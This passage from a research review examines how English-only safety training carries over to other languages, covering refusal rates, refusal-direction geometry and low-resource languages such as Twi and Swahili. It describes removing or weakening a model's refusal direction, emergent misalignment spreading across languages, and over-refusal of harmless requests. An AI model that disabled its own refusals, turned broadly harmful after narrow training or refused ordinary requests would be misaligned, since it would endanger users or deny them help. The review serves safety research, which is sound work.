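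Human judges, who described themselves as native or advanced speakers, compared the new answers with answers from the same model without this step. In the best cases, they preferred the new answers more than 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. They judged only 100 or 250 examples for each pair of languages, so an individual result could be off by 6 to 10 percentage points. AI judges covered many more combinations, and their preferences broadly matched those of the human judges.

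Ratings in another language sometimes worked better than ratings in the user's own language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a Spanish reward model learns to favor incidental features of its Spanish training data, such as particular words, and that a model trained to write in Spanish learns to exploit this. An English reward model would favor different features, which rarely appear in Spanish text. Their direct evidence is slight, since simple word counts predicted 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another.

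English was most often the best source of ratings. Translating the ratings and training a new reward model in the target language did not help. Averaged over 30 language pairs, this approach won 57.5% of comparisons, against 58.8% without translation.

Some of what carried over may be a simple preference for longer answers, which works the same way in every language and requires no understanding of Spanish. The conversation reward models were sometimes less accurate than a rule based only on an answer's length, and they agreed with that rule on 72.6% of examples. Wu and colleagues point out that the agreement is far from complete, so length can't fully explain the transfer.

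Example answers transferred to other languages less well than ratings did. When Wu and colleagues replaced the target-language examples with translated ones, the summaries became substantially worse, though part of the loss came from a difference in style between news articles and how-to guides. They tested only languages with plenty of text, and expect weaker transfer on tasks where a good answer depends on culture.

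### Refusals

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* contains the most direct test of English-only refusal training. It introduces RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages. Each training example pairs a harmful request with two answers, a refusal marked as better and a compliant answer marked as worse. The test set has 1,400 requests in each language, split evenly across 14 categories of harm.

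RefusEU started with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, in versions whose refusals other developers had already disabled. Those developers had removed the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests. RefusEU then ran DPO on preference pairs in English alone, in six high-resource languages, in all 12 languages, or in all except English. The table gives the unsafe-response rate, averaged over languages. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The other six are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which have less text than these but far more than Twi.

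| Version of the model | Training pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, other six | 8B, all 12 | 70B, high-resource | 70B, other six | 70B, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original | none | 2.0% | 18.5% | 10.3% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Refusals removed | none | 59.8% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 68.7% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 9.1% | 5.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
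| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Training on fewer than 3,000 English preference pairs removed most of the unsafe answers in every language. But the larger 70B model still gave unsafe answers 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 2.1% in Polish and almost zero in English. In the six languages with less text, the 70B model gave unsafe answers about twice as often after English-only training as Meta's original model did. Training on data in all 12 languages closed nearly all of that gap.

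The paper reports that balanced data gave the lowest unsafe rates at both model sizes, but its table supports this only for the 70B model. For the 8B model, balanced data had the highest unsafe rate of the four training sets, at 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for English-only data. The paper's conclusion that English training is not enough therefore rests mainly on the larger model. The table also gives only one figure per setup, so it does not show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

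English-only training helped the 8B model less than its unsafe-response rate suggests. The training made the model much less likely to reply in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The unsafe-response rate ignores the language of the reply, so a refusal in English to a Slovak request counted as a success. One of the 14 categories is self-harm, where a person in distress may need a reply that they can read. The 70B model almost always replied in the language of the question, so its higher unsafe rate is closer to what Slovak and Slovenian users would experience.

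#### How much to read into the comparison

The balanced set contained twelve times as many pairs as the English one, so the design can't show how much of the 70B model's improvement from 5.1% to 0.5% came from the added languages and how much from the added data. A run on about 35,000 English pairs would have helped separate the two, as would a run on 2,889 pairs spread over the 12 languages, similar to the fixed budget that Dang and colleagues used.

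Separate runs on the 8B model allow a fairer comparison, because each used 2,889 pairs in a single language. English training gave the lowest unsafe rate averaged over all 12 test languages, at 2.5%, compared with 3.5% for French and about 21% for Latvian. In seven of the 11 other languages, English pairs produced a lower rate than pairs in the language itself. For Latvian requests, for example, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Some of English's advantage may again reflect refusals in English, since training in a language tended to keep the model replying in it.

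The quality of the pairs also varied by language. A researcher checked 100 examples in each language, using machine translation into English. All the preferred answers were safe refusals. The rejected answers were supposed to be dangerous, but only 57 of the 100 German ones were, compared with 93 of the English ones. A pair teaches less about refusing harmful requests if both answers are harmless.

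Meta had safety-trained both starting models before other developers removed their refusals. Removing one direction from a model's internal states doesn't necessarily erase what it learned about which requests are harmful. The English pairs may have worked so quickly because they restored an ability that the model still had in Slovenian or Latvian. A model that had never been safety-trained might gain much less. Removing the refusals made DPO's effect large and easy to see, but it also makes the fall from 59.4% to 2.5% a poor estimate of what English training would achieve from scratch.

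RefusEU also tested refusal on the kind of requests it had trained on, generated by the same method and covering the same 14 categories of harm. Toxicity rates on two outside benchmarks were roughly 20% after refusals were removed, and fell below 5% after every type of training. These results are reassuring, but stopping a model from producing toxic text is easier than making it refuse an unfamiliar criminal request.

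Finally, every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal, and the main test contained only harmful requests. The team also checked general knowledge, which barely changed, and the fluency of answers to 50 ordinary tasks per language. Neither check measures whether the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. *How I Aligned Your Model* suggests how common such refusals could become. It reports that supervised fine-tuning on a multilingual mix of refusals and ordinary answers cut the unsafe rate of the open model Olmo 3 from 21.5% to 4.3%, but raised refusals of closely matched harmless requests from 2.7% to 28.4%. DPO then lowered those refusals to 19.8%. Human reviewers disputed about a third of the harmless labels, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. The Olmo training data did include answers to harmless requests,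 which can teach a model when to help, whereas RefusEU's pairs include none.

### Supervised fine-tuning and newer models

The results above come from preference training. Transfer looks less dependable when models are trained on example answers instead. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, fine-tuned small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 on English safety examples alone or on English and Italian together. Before fine-tuning, most of the models were less safe in Italian than in English. English-only fine-tuning sometimes failed to help in Italian, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian examples did not solve the problem, as bilingual fine-tuning repeatedly did worse than other remedies. Changing the instructions in the prompt was generally more effective.

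Italian has plenty of text and is related to English, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain these results. A possible reason is that fine-tuning itself disturbs a small model's existing safeguards. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training on harmless data changed models' safety. The change depended on the model and on the language of the data, and small models were the most vulnerable. If this happened in the Italian experiment, the English safety examples could have helped in some ways while the retraining did damage in others. Wu and Brandao used several small models, but their results don't show whether larger ones would behave as erratically.

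Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning to remove toxicity transferred poorly across languages, whereas their own DPO training transferred well. The experiments used different models, data and tests, so we can't tell from them whether preference pairs transfer better than example answers.

*One Anchor for All (2026)* reports a more hopeful result for models that take both images and text. Training on English safety data made them safer in languages the training left out. But the method changes only neurons that play a similar safety role across languages, and finding those neurons requires material in other languages. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary English-only training, which can change any parameter to reduce the loss.

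The evidence on reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, is thinner. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares the safety-aligned Qwen3-32B, running in reasoning mode, with an unaligned version of the same model. On the XSTest question set, safety alignment raised the rate of unnecessary refusals by 9 percentage points in English and by 3 to 7 points in Chinese, French, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Because the comparison starts from a finished model, it can't show how much of this increase came from English data. A controlled test would train a reasoning model on English safety pairs only. It would also check whether the model reasons in English when the question is in Thai, because reasoning in English could help it recognise a harmful request or make it lose details of the original.

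### Why these behaviours carry over differently

A model can learn to write less toxic text without understanding what the user wants or learning anything new about the user's language. It only has to make certain words and ideas less probable, and Li and colleagues traced those to a small group of neurons that promote toxic words in many languages at once. Training that suppresses something the model already does transfers easily. The loss of fluency and variety fits this account, since a model can avoid toxic text partly by using safer and more repetitive phrasing.

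A good answer has to do more than avoid something bad. English preference pairs can teach a model the qualities that don't depend on language, such as addressing the question and not stopping halfway, but they can't teach it which of two Turkish phrasings sounds natural. The original Aya already wrote reasonable answers in all 23 languages, so much of the remaining room for improvement may have been in these language-specific qualities. The difference between RLOO and DPO suggests that the training method matters too.

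Whether a model should refuse depends on the request, and the mother's question about fever syrup and the one about poisoning a relative may share most of their words in Swahili. English training can strengthen the link between recognising danger and refusing, but it helps only if the model recognises the danger in Swahili. The 70B model's weak spots in Slovenian and Slovak could come from failing to recognise danger in those languages. Refusing almost everything that resembles the training requests, or switching to English, can hide this problem in a small model. A fall in the unsafe-response rate is therefore harder to interpret than a fall in toxicity.

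The experiments also had very different starting points. The RefusEU models answered more than half of all harmful requests before training, which left room for a large improvement, while Dang and colleagues began with a model that already performed well. None of these studies trained a single model on English alone and then measured its toxicity, quality and refusal. Some of the apparent difference between the three behaviours may therefore come from differences in the models and tests.

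Because of the languages tested, all of these results probably look better than they would in much of Africa or Southeast Asia. Li and colleagues worked with 17 languages that have at least a moderate amount of text, Dang and colleagues with the 23 that Aya already supported, Wu and colleagues with six, and the RefusEU team with 12 from Europe. None of them tested Swahili, Twi or Javanese. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least pretraining text, so English preference data would probably have even less effect in a language such as Twi.

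## Why does safety behaviour reach some languages and not others?

English training can change a model's answers in another language because the model uses many of the same internal parts for both languages. The more similar its internal states are for the same request in English and Hindi, the more an English training example changes the Hindi answer. These states are similar for languages with plenty of training text. For low-resource languages, researchers disagree about whether models fail to detect harmful requests or detect them and answer anyway.

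### How an English example can change a Swahili answer

A model converts each token of a request into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and after the last layer the model turns them into probabilities for the next token.

The middle layers hold less information about which language the user wrote in than the first and last layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a test in which a simple classifier predicted the language from the hidden state of a model that handles English and several Indic languages. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for random guessing. Requests in different languages therefore look much more alike in the middle of the network, though some information about the language remains.

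*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models trained on different mixtures of languages used very similar internal features for all their languages and selected the words of a particular language mostly in the later layers. By changing a small group of features, the researchers could replace the output language with another. Models trained without any English had the same structure, so the shared features can't simply be features of English.

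Part of the similarity in how models represent different languages may not depend on training the languages together. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language. Rotating one model's hidden states recovered another's better than chance for every pair. The paper suggests that texts in all languages describe the same world, and that models converge on similar representations of it.

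The arithmetic of a single neuron shows why this similarity matters for training. A neuron multiplies the hidden state $x$ by its own list of weights $w$, adds up the products, and becomes active if the sum is large enough. Suppose the neuron helps to produce a dangerous answer, and an English training example pushes its activity down. The training step changes the weights by a multiple of the English hidden state:

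$$w_{\text{new}} = w - c\,x_{\text{en}}$$

Here $c$ is a small positive number. For the same request in Swahili, with hidden state $x_{\text{sw}}$, the neuron's sum therefore changes by $-c\,(x_{\text{en}} \cdot x_{\text{sw}})$, where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the English state is (2, 1), the Swahili state is (1.5, 1), the Twi state is (−0.5, 1), and $c$ is 0.2. The English sum falls by 0.2 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 1. The Swahili sum falls by 0.2 × (2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1) = 0.8, although nobody trained on Swahili. The Twi sum doesn't change, because 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1 = 0. In a real model, training also changes the earlier layers that produce the hidden states, so the changes don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but they still depend on the overlap between the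 states.

### Toxic words in many languages at once

Li and colleagues looked for neurons of this kind to explain why English preference training made mGPT less toxic in 17 languages. They describe each neuron by two lists of numbers, a key vector and a value vector. The key vector determines which hidden states activate the neuron. An active neuron adds its value vector to the hidden state, which makes some words more probable.

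Li and colleagues first trained a classifier on English online comments to find the direction in the hidden state that separates toxic from ordinary text. It classified 94.3% of held-out comments correctly, though labelling every comment non-toxic would have scored about 90%. They then took the 100 neurons whose value vectors lay closest to this direction and kept those that became active when English prompts led the model to produce toxic text. That left 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons.

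The value vectors of these neurons raised the probability of related words in several languages. One promoted "propaganda", "corrupt" and "conspiracy", along with fragments of Russian and German words on the same theme. Toxic prompts in many languages activated the same neurons, so the key vectors were multilingual too. After training on English pairs, the activity of these neurons fell across all the languages.

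These observations could be a coincidence, so Li and colleagues also changed the activity of the neurons directly, without any training. Lowering it in all 36 reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on the scorer's scale. Raising it in four made the model continue harmless sentence openings in Chinese, French and Spanish with obscene text. This is good evidence that the neurons help cause toxic text in several languages, but the researchers did this work mainly on mGPT, the smallest model in their study.

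Refusals may depend on a similarly small group of neurons. *Who Transfers Safety?* reports a set of neurons that regulates safety behaviour in several languages, and training could target that set.

### Predicting where the training will work

If transfer depends on overlap, a developer should be able to estimate transfer before training. Li and colleagues tried this with bilingual sentence retrieval, using 200 toxic prompts available in every language they tested. For a prompt in Korean, for example, they checked whether the English prompt with the closest hidden states in mGPT was its translation. Retrieval accuracy is the share of correct matches, averaged over the model's layers.

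Retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the fall in toxicity after English training, which accounts for about half of the differences between languages. With fewer than 20 languages, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.4 and 0.9. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had both the highest accuracy and the largest falls, and the pattern was similar in the larger BLOOM model and Llama 2.

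The seven best languages are related to English and use the Latin alphabet, while the languages where toxicity fell least had the least pretraining text. Retrieval may therefore partly be a proxy for relatedness to English or the amount of pretraining text. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) helps separate these explanations, though for a different skill, learning a task from examples in the prompt. The similarity of two languages' representations in the model's last layer predicted transfer between them substantially better than linguistic similarity did, although the strength of the relationship varied with the task and the model.

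Improving a good predictor doesn't necessarily improve the results it predicts. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), researchers trained a small model of 270 million parameters to represent sentences and their translations more similarly, then trained it on other tasks. The closer match did not reliably improve results in the other language. One possible reason the paper examines is that the two kinds of training push the parameters in opposite directions. So low retrieval accuracy in Twi is a useful warning, but raising it artificially might not make a model any safer in Twi.

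### The refusal direction as a measuring instrument

To study refusals rather than toxicity, researchers compare a model's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. For a set of harmful requests $H$, a set of harmless ones $N$ and a layer $l$, the refusal direction is

$$r_l = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_l(x)$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the hidden state at that layer for request $x$, read at a fixed position near the end of the request. The first term is the average state for harmful requests and the second the average for harmless ones. Researchers can calculate $r_l$ separately for each language and compare the results by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions coincide, 0 if they have nothing in common and −1 if they are opposite.

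Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, measured refusal directions in English and 13 other languages, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in each. The directions were nearly parallel across languages. To test whether they influence refusal or just accompany it, the team altered models' hidden states along these directions as the models ran. When the team strengthened the English direction in Google's Gemma 2 9B, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse fell to 0% in most languages. Directions measured in German and Thai worked about as well.

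The paper's title limits its finding to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses harmful requests reliably. Yoruba was not one of them. The three models that Wang and colleagues examined most closely failed to refuse between 57% and 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and Gemma still failed to refuse 28% after the English direction was strengthened. The finding therefore describes languages that safety training has already reached, and it can't be used to predict whether the training will reach a new one.

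Parallel directions also don't guarantee equal safety. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate groups in English but overlapped more in the other languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

The team thinks the overlap explains why models comply more often outside English, but their Yoruba result does not fit this explanation well. Llama scored 0.32 in Yoruba, better than in German, yet it failed to refuse 83% of the Yoruba requests, compared with 3.5% of the German ones. The team attributes the Yoruba score to harmful requests that lie close together without being well separated from the harmless ones.

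### A test on Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, so Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on three more: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia; and Tajik, which is close to Persian. She used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and counted the harmful requests that it did not refuse. The count includes garbled replies that don't refuse, so it isn't quite the unsafe-response rate.

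| Language | Harmful requests not refused | After strengthening the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | not applicable | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The English direction affected refusals in all three languages, though much less completely in Bashkir and Tajik. In Tajik, the model went from refusing almost none of the harmful requests to refusing more than half, with no training in between.

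Ivanova then measured directions in the other languages and tested them with the opposite intervention, which is meant to weaken refusals. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one on most languages. The Bashkir direction had very little effect on English, where the share of requests the model did not refuse went from 4.9% to 5.9%. In Bashkir, that share fell from 88% to 72%, so the intervention made the model refuse more often.

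Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably changes refusals in any language, but her Tajik results are mixed. Weakening the Tajik direction raised the share of requests the model did not refuse from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian. It had no effect in Tajik, where the model already refused only 8% of requests. So the direction measured in Tajik probably contains some of what drives refusals, along with a lot of noise.

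This result is less surprising given how the direction is calculated. The calculation averages hidden states over harmful requests, and if the model refuses hardly any of them, those states contain little related to refusal. The direction then mostly reflects how the two sets of requests differ in subject and wording. The failure of the Bashkir direction is therefore caused by missing safety behaviour in Bashkir as much as it explains it.

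Measuring at a single layer can also make a language's signal look less similar to the English one than it is. Ivanova compared directions at layer 30, where the English direction was most effective, and the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with it. Across all layers, however, the Bashkir signal matched English best around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25.

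The study's main weakness is its translations. Software translated all the requests, and Ivanova checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, though she is not a native speaker of any of the three languages. She was least sure of the Bashkir. A translation that lost the harmful meaning would also give the model nothing to refuse.

### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had better test material in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Their dataset, LoDNA, covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers on the team corrected machine translations of harmful English requests, then rewrote them to suit local usage. Each request therefore has a translated and a localised version, which should differ only in cultural wording.

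The team then measured how far harmful requests in each language move the hidden state in the English refusal direction. They subtracted the average state for harmless prompts in, say, Swahili from the average for harmful Swahili prompts, which gives a direction $r^{\text{sw}}$. The signed retained component is the part of the English direction that this recovers:

$$R = \frac{r^{\text{en}} \cdot r^{\text{sw}}}{r^{\text{en}} \cdot r^{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

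For translated Swahili prompts in Llama at layer 16, $R$ is 4.73 / 17.32, or about 27%. Harmful Swahili requests move the state only about 59% as far as harmful English requests do, and only partly in the same direction. The cosine between the two directions is 0.46, and 0.46 × 0.59 is again about 0.27. If Swahili requests moved the state exactly as English ones do, $R$ would be 100%.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
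|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and six are negative, so in those six cases harmful requests moved the state slightly away from the English refusal direction. Swahili in Llama is the only clear case of transfer. Oppong and colleagues call it specific to the model's architecture, but all three models have very similar designs and differ more in their training data. The amount and kind of Swahili text in that data seem a likelier cause, though the study can't test this.

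Cultural rewriting made little difference. In Llama, localised Swahili prompts retained 27.7% of the English signal, against 27.3% for translated ones. Across the table, the two versions had nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.996, though some of this agreement comes from subtracting the same harmless average from both. Plain translations already showed the loss of the English signal, so local idiom can't be its main cause.

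#### What the geometry leaves open

Oppong and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger ones may handle the languages differently. Their evidence is also correlational, because they measured directions in the models' hidden states but did not alter those states to see whether refusals changed. Amharic text breaks into so many small tokens that tokenization itself may distort the measurements.

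The study has no control language, meaning one in which the same models refuse reliably and the retained component should be high. Oppong and colleagues write that no suitable one exists for open models of this size, but Wang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama refused 96.5% of harmful requests in German and 90% in Thai. Measuring the retained component in German would show whether 6% in Twi is low enough to be alarming.

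The team considers AI judges unreliable in these languages, so instead of counting refusals in the models' answers, they estimated the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili *samahani*. This probability averaged about 1% for both kinds of prompt. This method would miss a refusal in other words or in an unexpected language, and a model that writes broken Twi will rarely produce the standard phrase, however it interprets the request.

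This estimate also agrees poorly with the geometry. Averaged over models, the probability of a refusal phrase was highest in Hausa, at nearly 4%, compared with about 0.2% in the other three languages. But Hausa had some of the weakest retained components, so if the geometry determined refusals, its probability should have been among the lowest.

Native speakers' judgments of the answers provide some support. They rated Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili, the one case with a high retained component. They also found that Mistral had complied with a harmful request in coherent Swahili, so at least sometimes the model understood the language and still didn't refuse.

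### Do the studies contradict each other?

Wang and colleagues describe a universal refusal direction, while Oppong and colleagues conclude that no universal representation of harm exists in the languages they studied. But their methods test different things. Altering the hidden state shows whether the model can be made to refuse in a language. The retained component shows whether harmful requests in that language trigger refusal by themselves.

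Both can be true of the same language, as in Ivanova's Bashkir results. The English direction made the model refuse far more Bashkir requests, so the model could refuse them, but the requests rarely triggered refusal on their own. Yet the direction measured in Bashkir was almost unrelated to the English one at the layer she used, as in most of the LoDNA results.

*Decided Upstream* offers one explanation. In the model it studied, the hidden-state difference between harmful and harmless requests was very similar in English and the Indic languages (a cosine of 0.90 at layer 11). The change that accompanied a refusal came mostly in later layers, in a direction almost unrelated to that difference (a cosine of 0.10 at most). A model can therefore detect harmful requests about equally well in two languages but refuse them much more often in one.

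Researchers disagree about whether models can detect harmful requests in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that they can. Across 23 languages, refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, yet a harm direction measured in high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in most of the others. On this account, the model has the information it needs to refuse but doesn't use it. However, the separation was smaller in low-resource languages, so the signal may be too weak to trigger a refusal.

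*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) challenges the result because the harmless requests in the comparison were easy to tell from the harmful ones. A model might distinguish a request for poison from a request for a poem by subject alone. The paper reports results for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the mother's question about fever syrup compared with the question about poisoning a relative.

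Its score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen harmful request as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On easy comparisons, the score stayed above 0.98 even in Amharic and Swahili. On hard ones, it fell by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages but by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource languages, enough to lower a score of 0.98 to between 0.56 and 0.78.

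This is the stronger evidence about the requests that matter most in practice. If a model can tell only that a Swahili message is about medicines and overdoses, it can't refuse someone planning a poisoning and still help a mother asking for advice. Strengthening its refusals through English training would make it refuse both.

No study has yet made all of these measurements on the same models and languages. A convincing study would test one model in several languages, including German as a control. It would use closely matched harmful and harmless requests written by native speakers, and count actual refusals as well as measure the geometry.

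### Shared pathways also carry faults

Training that spreads good behaviour from English to other languages can spread bad behaviour too. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to answer programming questions with insecure code, and it also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

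Training on wrong advice has a similar effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers in any one of several subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for anyone relying on human reviewers, who are most likely to miss subtle errors.

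*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tested whether the damage crosses languages by training Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on insecure text in English and evaluating it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The misbehaviour appeared in all eight languages, though unevenly. The network seemed to have a shared misalignment direction, and transfer was strongest in the languages whose representations overlapped most with it. Similarly, in the toxicity result, English training helped most in the languages that the model represented most like English.

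Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it far from universal in 12 open models. Two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave in entirely different ways, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Matching rates in Yoruba and Portuguese could therefore reflect different problems.

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that training on harmless data raised compliance with harmful requests four-fold in some settings. Training in languages other than English often changed models' internal representations less than English training did, but these smaller changes still pushed models towards complying or refusing too much. The size of an internal change is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. A developer who tests a newly trained model only in English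 can miss a fault that the training introduced in another language, such as Hausa.

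## How much training data in the other language closes the gap?

In several recent experiments, researchers cut unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Kurdish to a few percent without anyone writing new answers in those languages. One method needs only translated requests, and others use about 800 translated request-answer pairs. These methods are less reliable at getting the model to reply in the user's language, and most of the experiments give little evidence on whether the model still helps with harmless requests.

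### Translated requests without answers

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a second goal to ordinary English preference training. Their data contained 2,835 English requests, each with a safe answer marked as better and an unsafe one marked as worse. GPT-4o translated the requests, but not the answers, into Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish.

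In the previous section's two-number example, English training changed nothing in Twi because the Twi hidden state didn't overlap with the English one. Bu and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes the model to produce overlapping states for the same request in different languages. They call this term the multilingual consistency loss and calculate it in four steps.

1. The model reads one request in all ten languages. For each version, the method takes the hidden state at the last token of the request in the final layer. The model chooses the first token of its answer from this state.
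2. A small set of extra weights, which the model learns during the same training, turns each state into a shorter list of numbers. The method then scales every list to length 1, which gives ten arrows of equal length that differ only in direction.
3. The method puts the arrows side by side in a matrix and calculates its singular values, which describe how the arrows spread over separate directions. If all ten arrows point the same way, the first singular value is √10, or about 3.2, and the other nine are 0. If the arrows are all at right angles to each other, every singular value is 1.
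4. The loss rewards the model for making the first singular value large compared with the rest.

For $m$ languages with singular values $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots \ge v_m$, the loss for one request is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{e^{v_1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{v_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting that controls how hard the loss pushes. Suppose there are only two languages and $T$ is 0.2. If the English and Kurdish arrows are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training turns the arrows until their cosine is 0.6, the singular values become 1.26 and 0.63, and the loss falls to about 0.04.

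The loss compares a request only with its own translations, so it needs no answers at all. The answers enter through DPO on the English pairs, and training minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. DPO makes a refusal more probable after the English request. The consistency loss brings the Kurdish request close to the same internal state, so a refusal becomes more probable there too.

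The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 180 harmful requests per language. Each figure is the share of answers that GPT-4o did not grade as safe.

| Language | Original model | English-only DPO | DPO with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Bengali | 46.7% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Urdu | 66.1% | 49.4% | 7.2% |
| Pashto | 78.9% | 70.0% | 8.9% |
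| Kurdish | 87.8% | 82.8% | 2.8% |
| Swahili | 93.9% | 92.8% | 7.2% |

The middle column shows the effect of English-only training in languages that the experiments on toxicity, answer quality and European refusals did not cover. The training helped somewhat in Bengali and Urdu and hardly at all in Swahili.

The Swahili figures in the table probably overstate the danger. On MultiJail, where the judge could also mark an answer as invalid, the original model answered 30.8% of Swahili requests unsafely. English-only DPO lowered this to 25.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 0.6%. Many of the Swahili answers in the table may therefore have been muddled text that the judge scored low. On MultiJail, the average unsafe-response rate also fell from 8.1% to 0.5% in five languages absent from training (Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese).

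#### What the model may have learned instead

The consistency loss does not keep the states of different requests apart, so a model could satisfy it by treating almost every Kurdish request as the same kind. The training data would not correct this, because Bu and colleagues kept only requests whose better answer was safe and whose worse answer was unsafe. A model that only learned to refuse in Kurdish would score well on both tests. Bu and colleagues did not measure how often the trained model refuses harmless requests, such as a Swahili-speaking mother's question about fever syrup, so the training might leave such users worse off.

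Two of their other results make this worry more serious. In one run, they damaged 30% of the translated sentences by cutting them short or inserting irrelevant material, and the share of safe answers stayed at about 96%. This suggests that the method can tolerate poor translations, but also that the model doesn't need to understand a request to refuse it. They also found that the model often answered in English when the request was in a low-resource language. That fits the design, because the method pulls the final-layer state towards English, and the model chooses its first token from that state.

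Qwen's score on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions in 14 languages fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while the score of Google's Gemma 2 rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. Applying the loss at a middle layer preserved more of Qwen's knowledge but made it less safe.

In the earlier experiment, the researchers trained the match between translations first and the task afterwards, and a closer match didn't reliably help. Bu and colleagues trained both together, and refusing is also a simpler behaviour than most tasks.

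### A model as its own teacher

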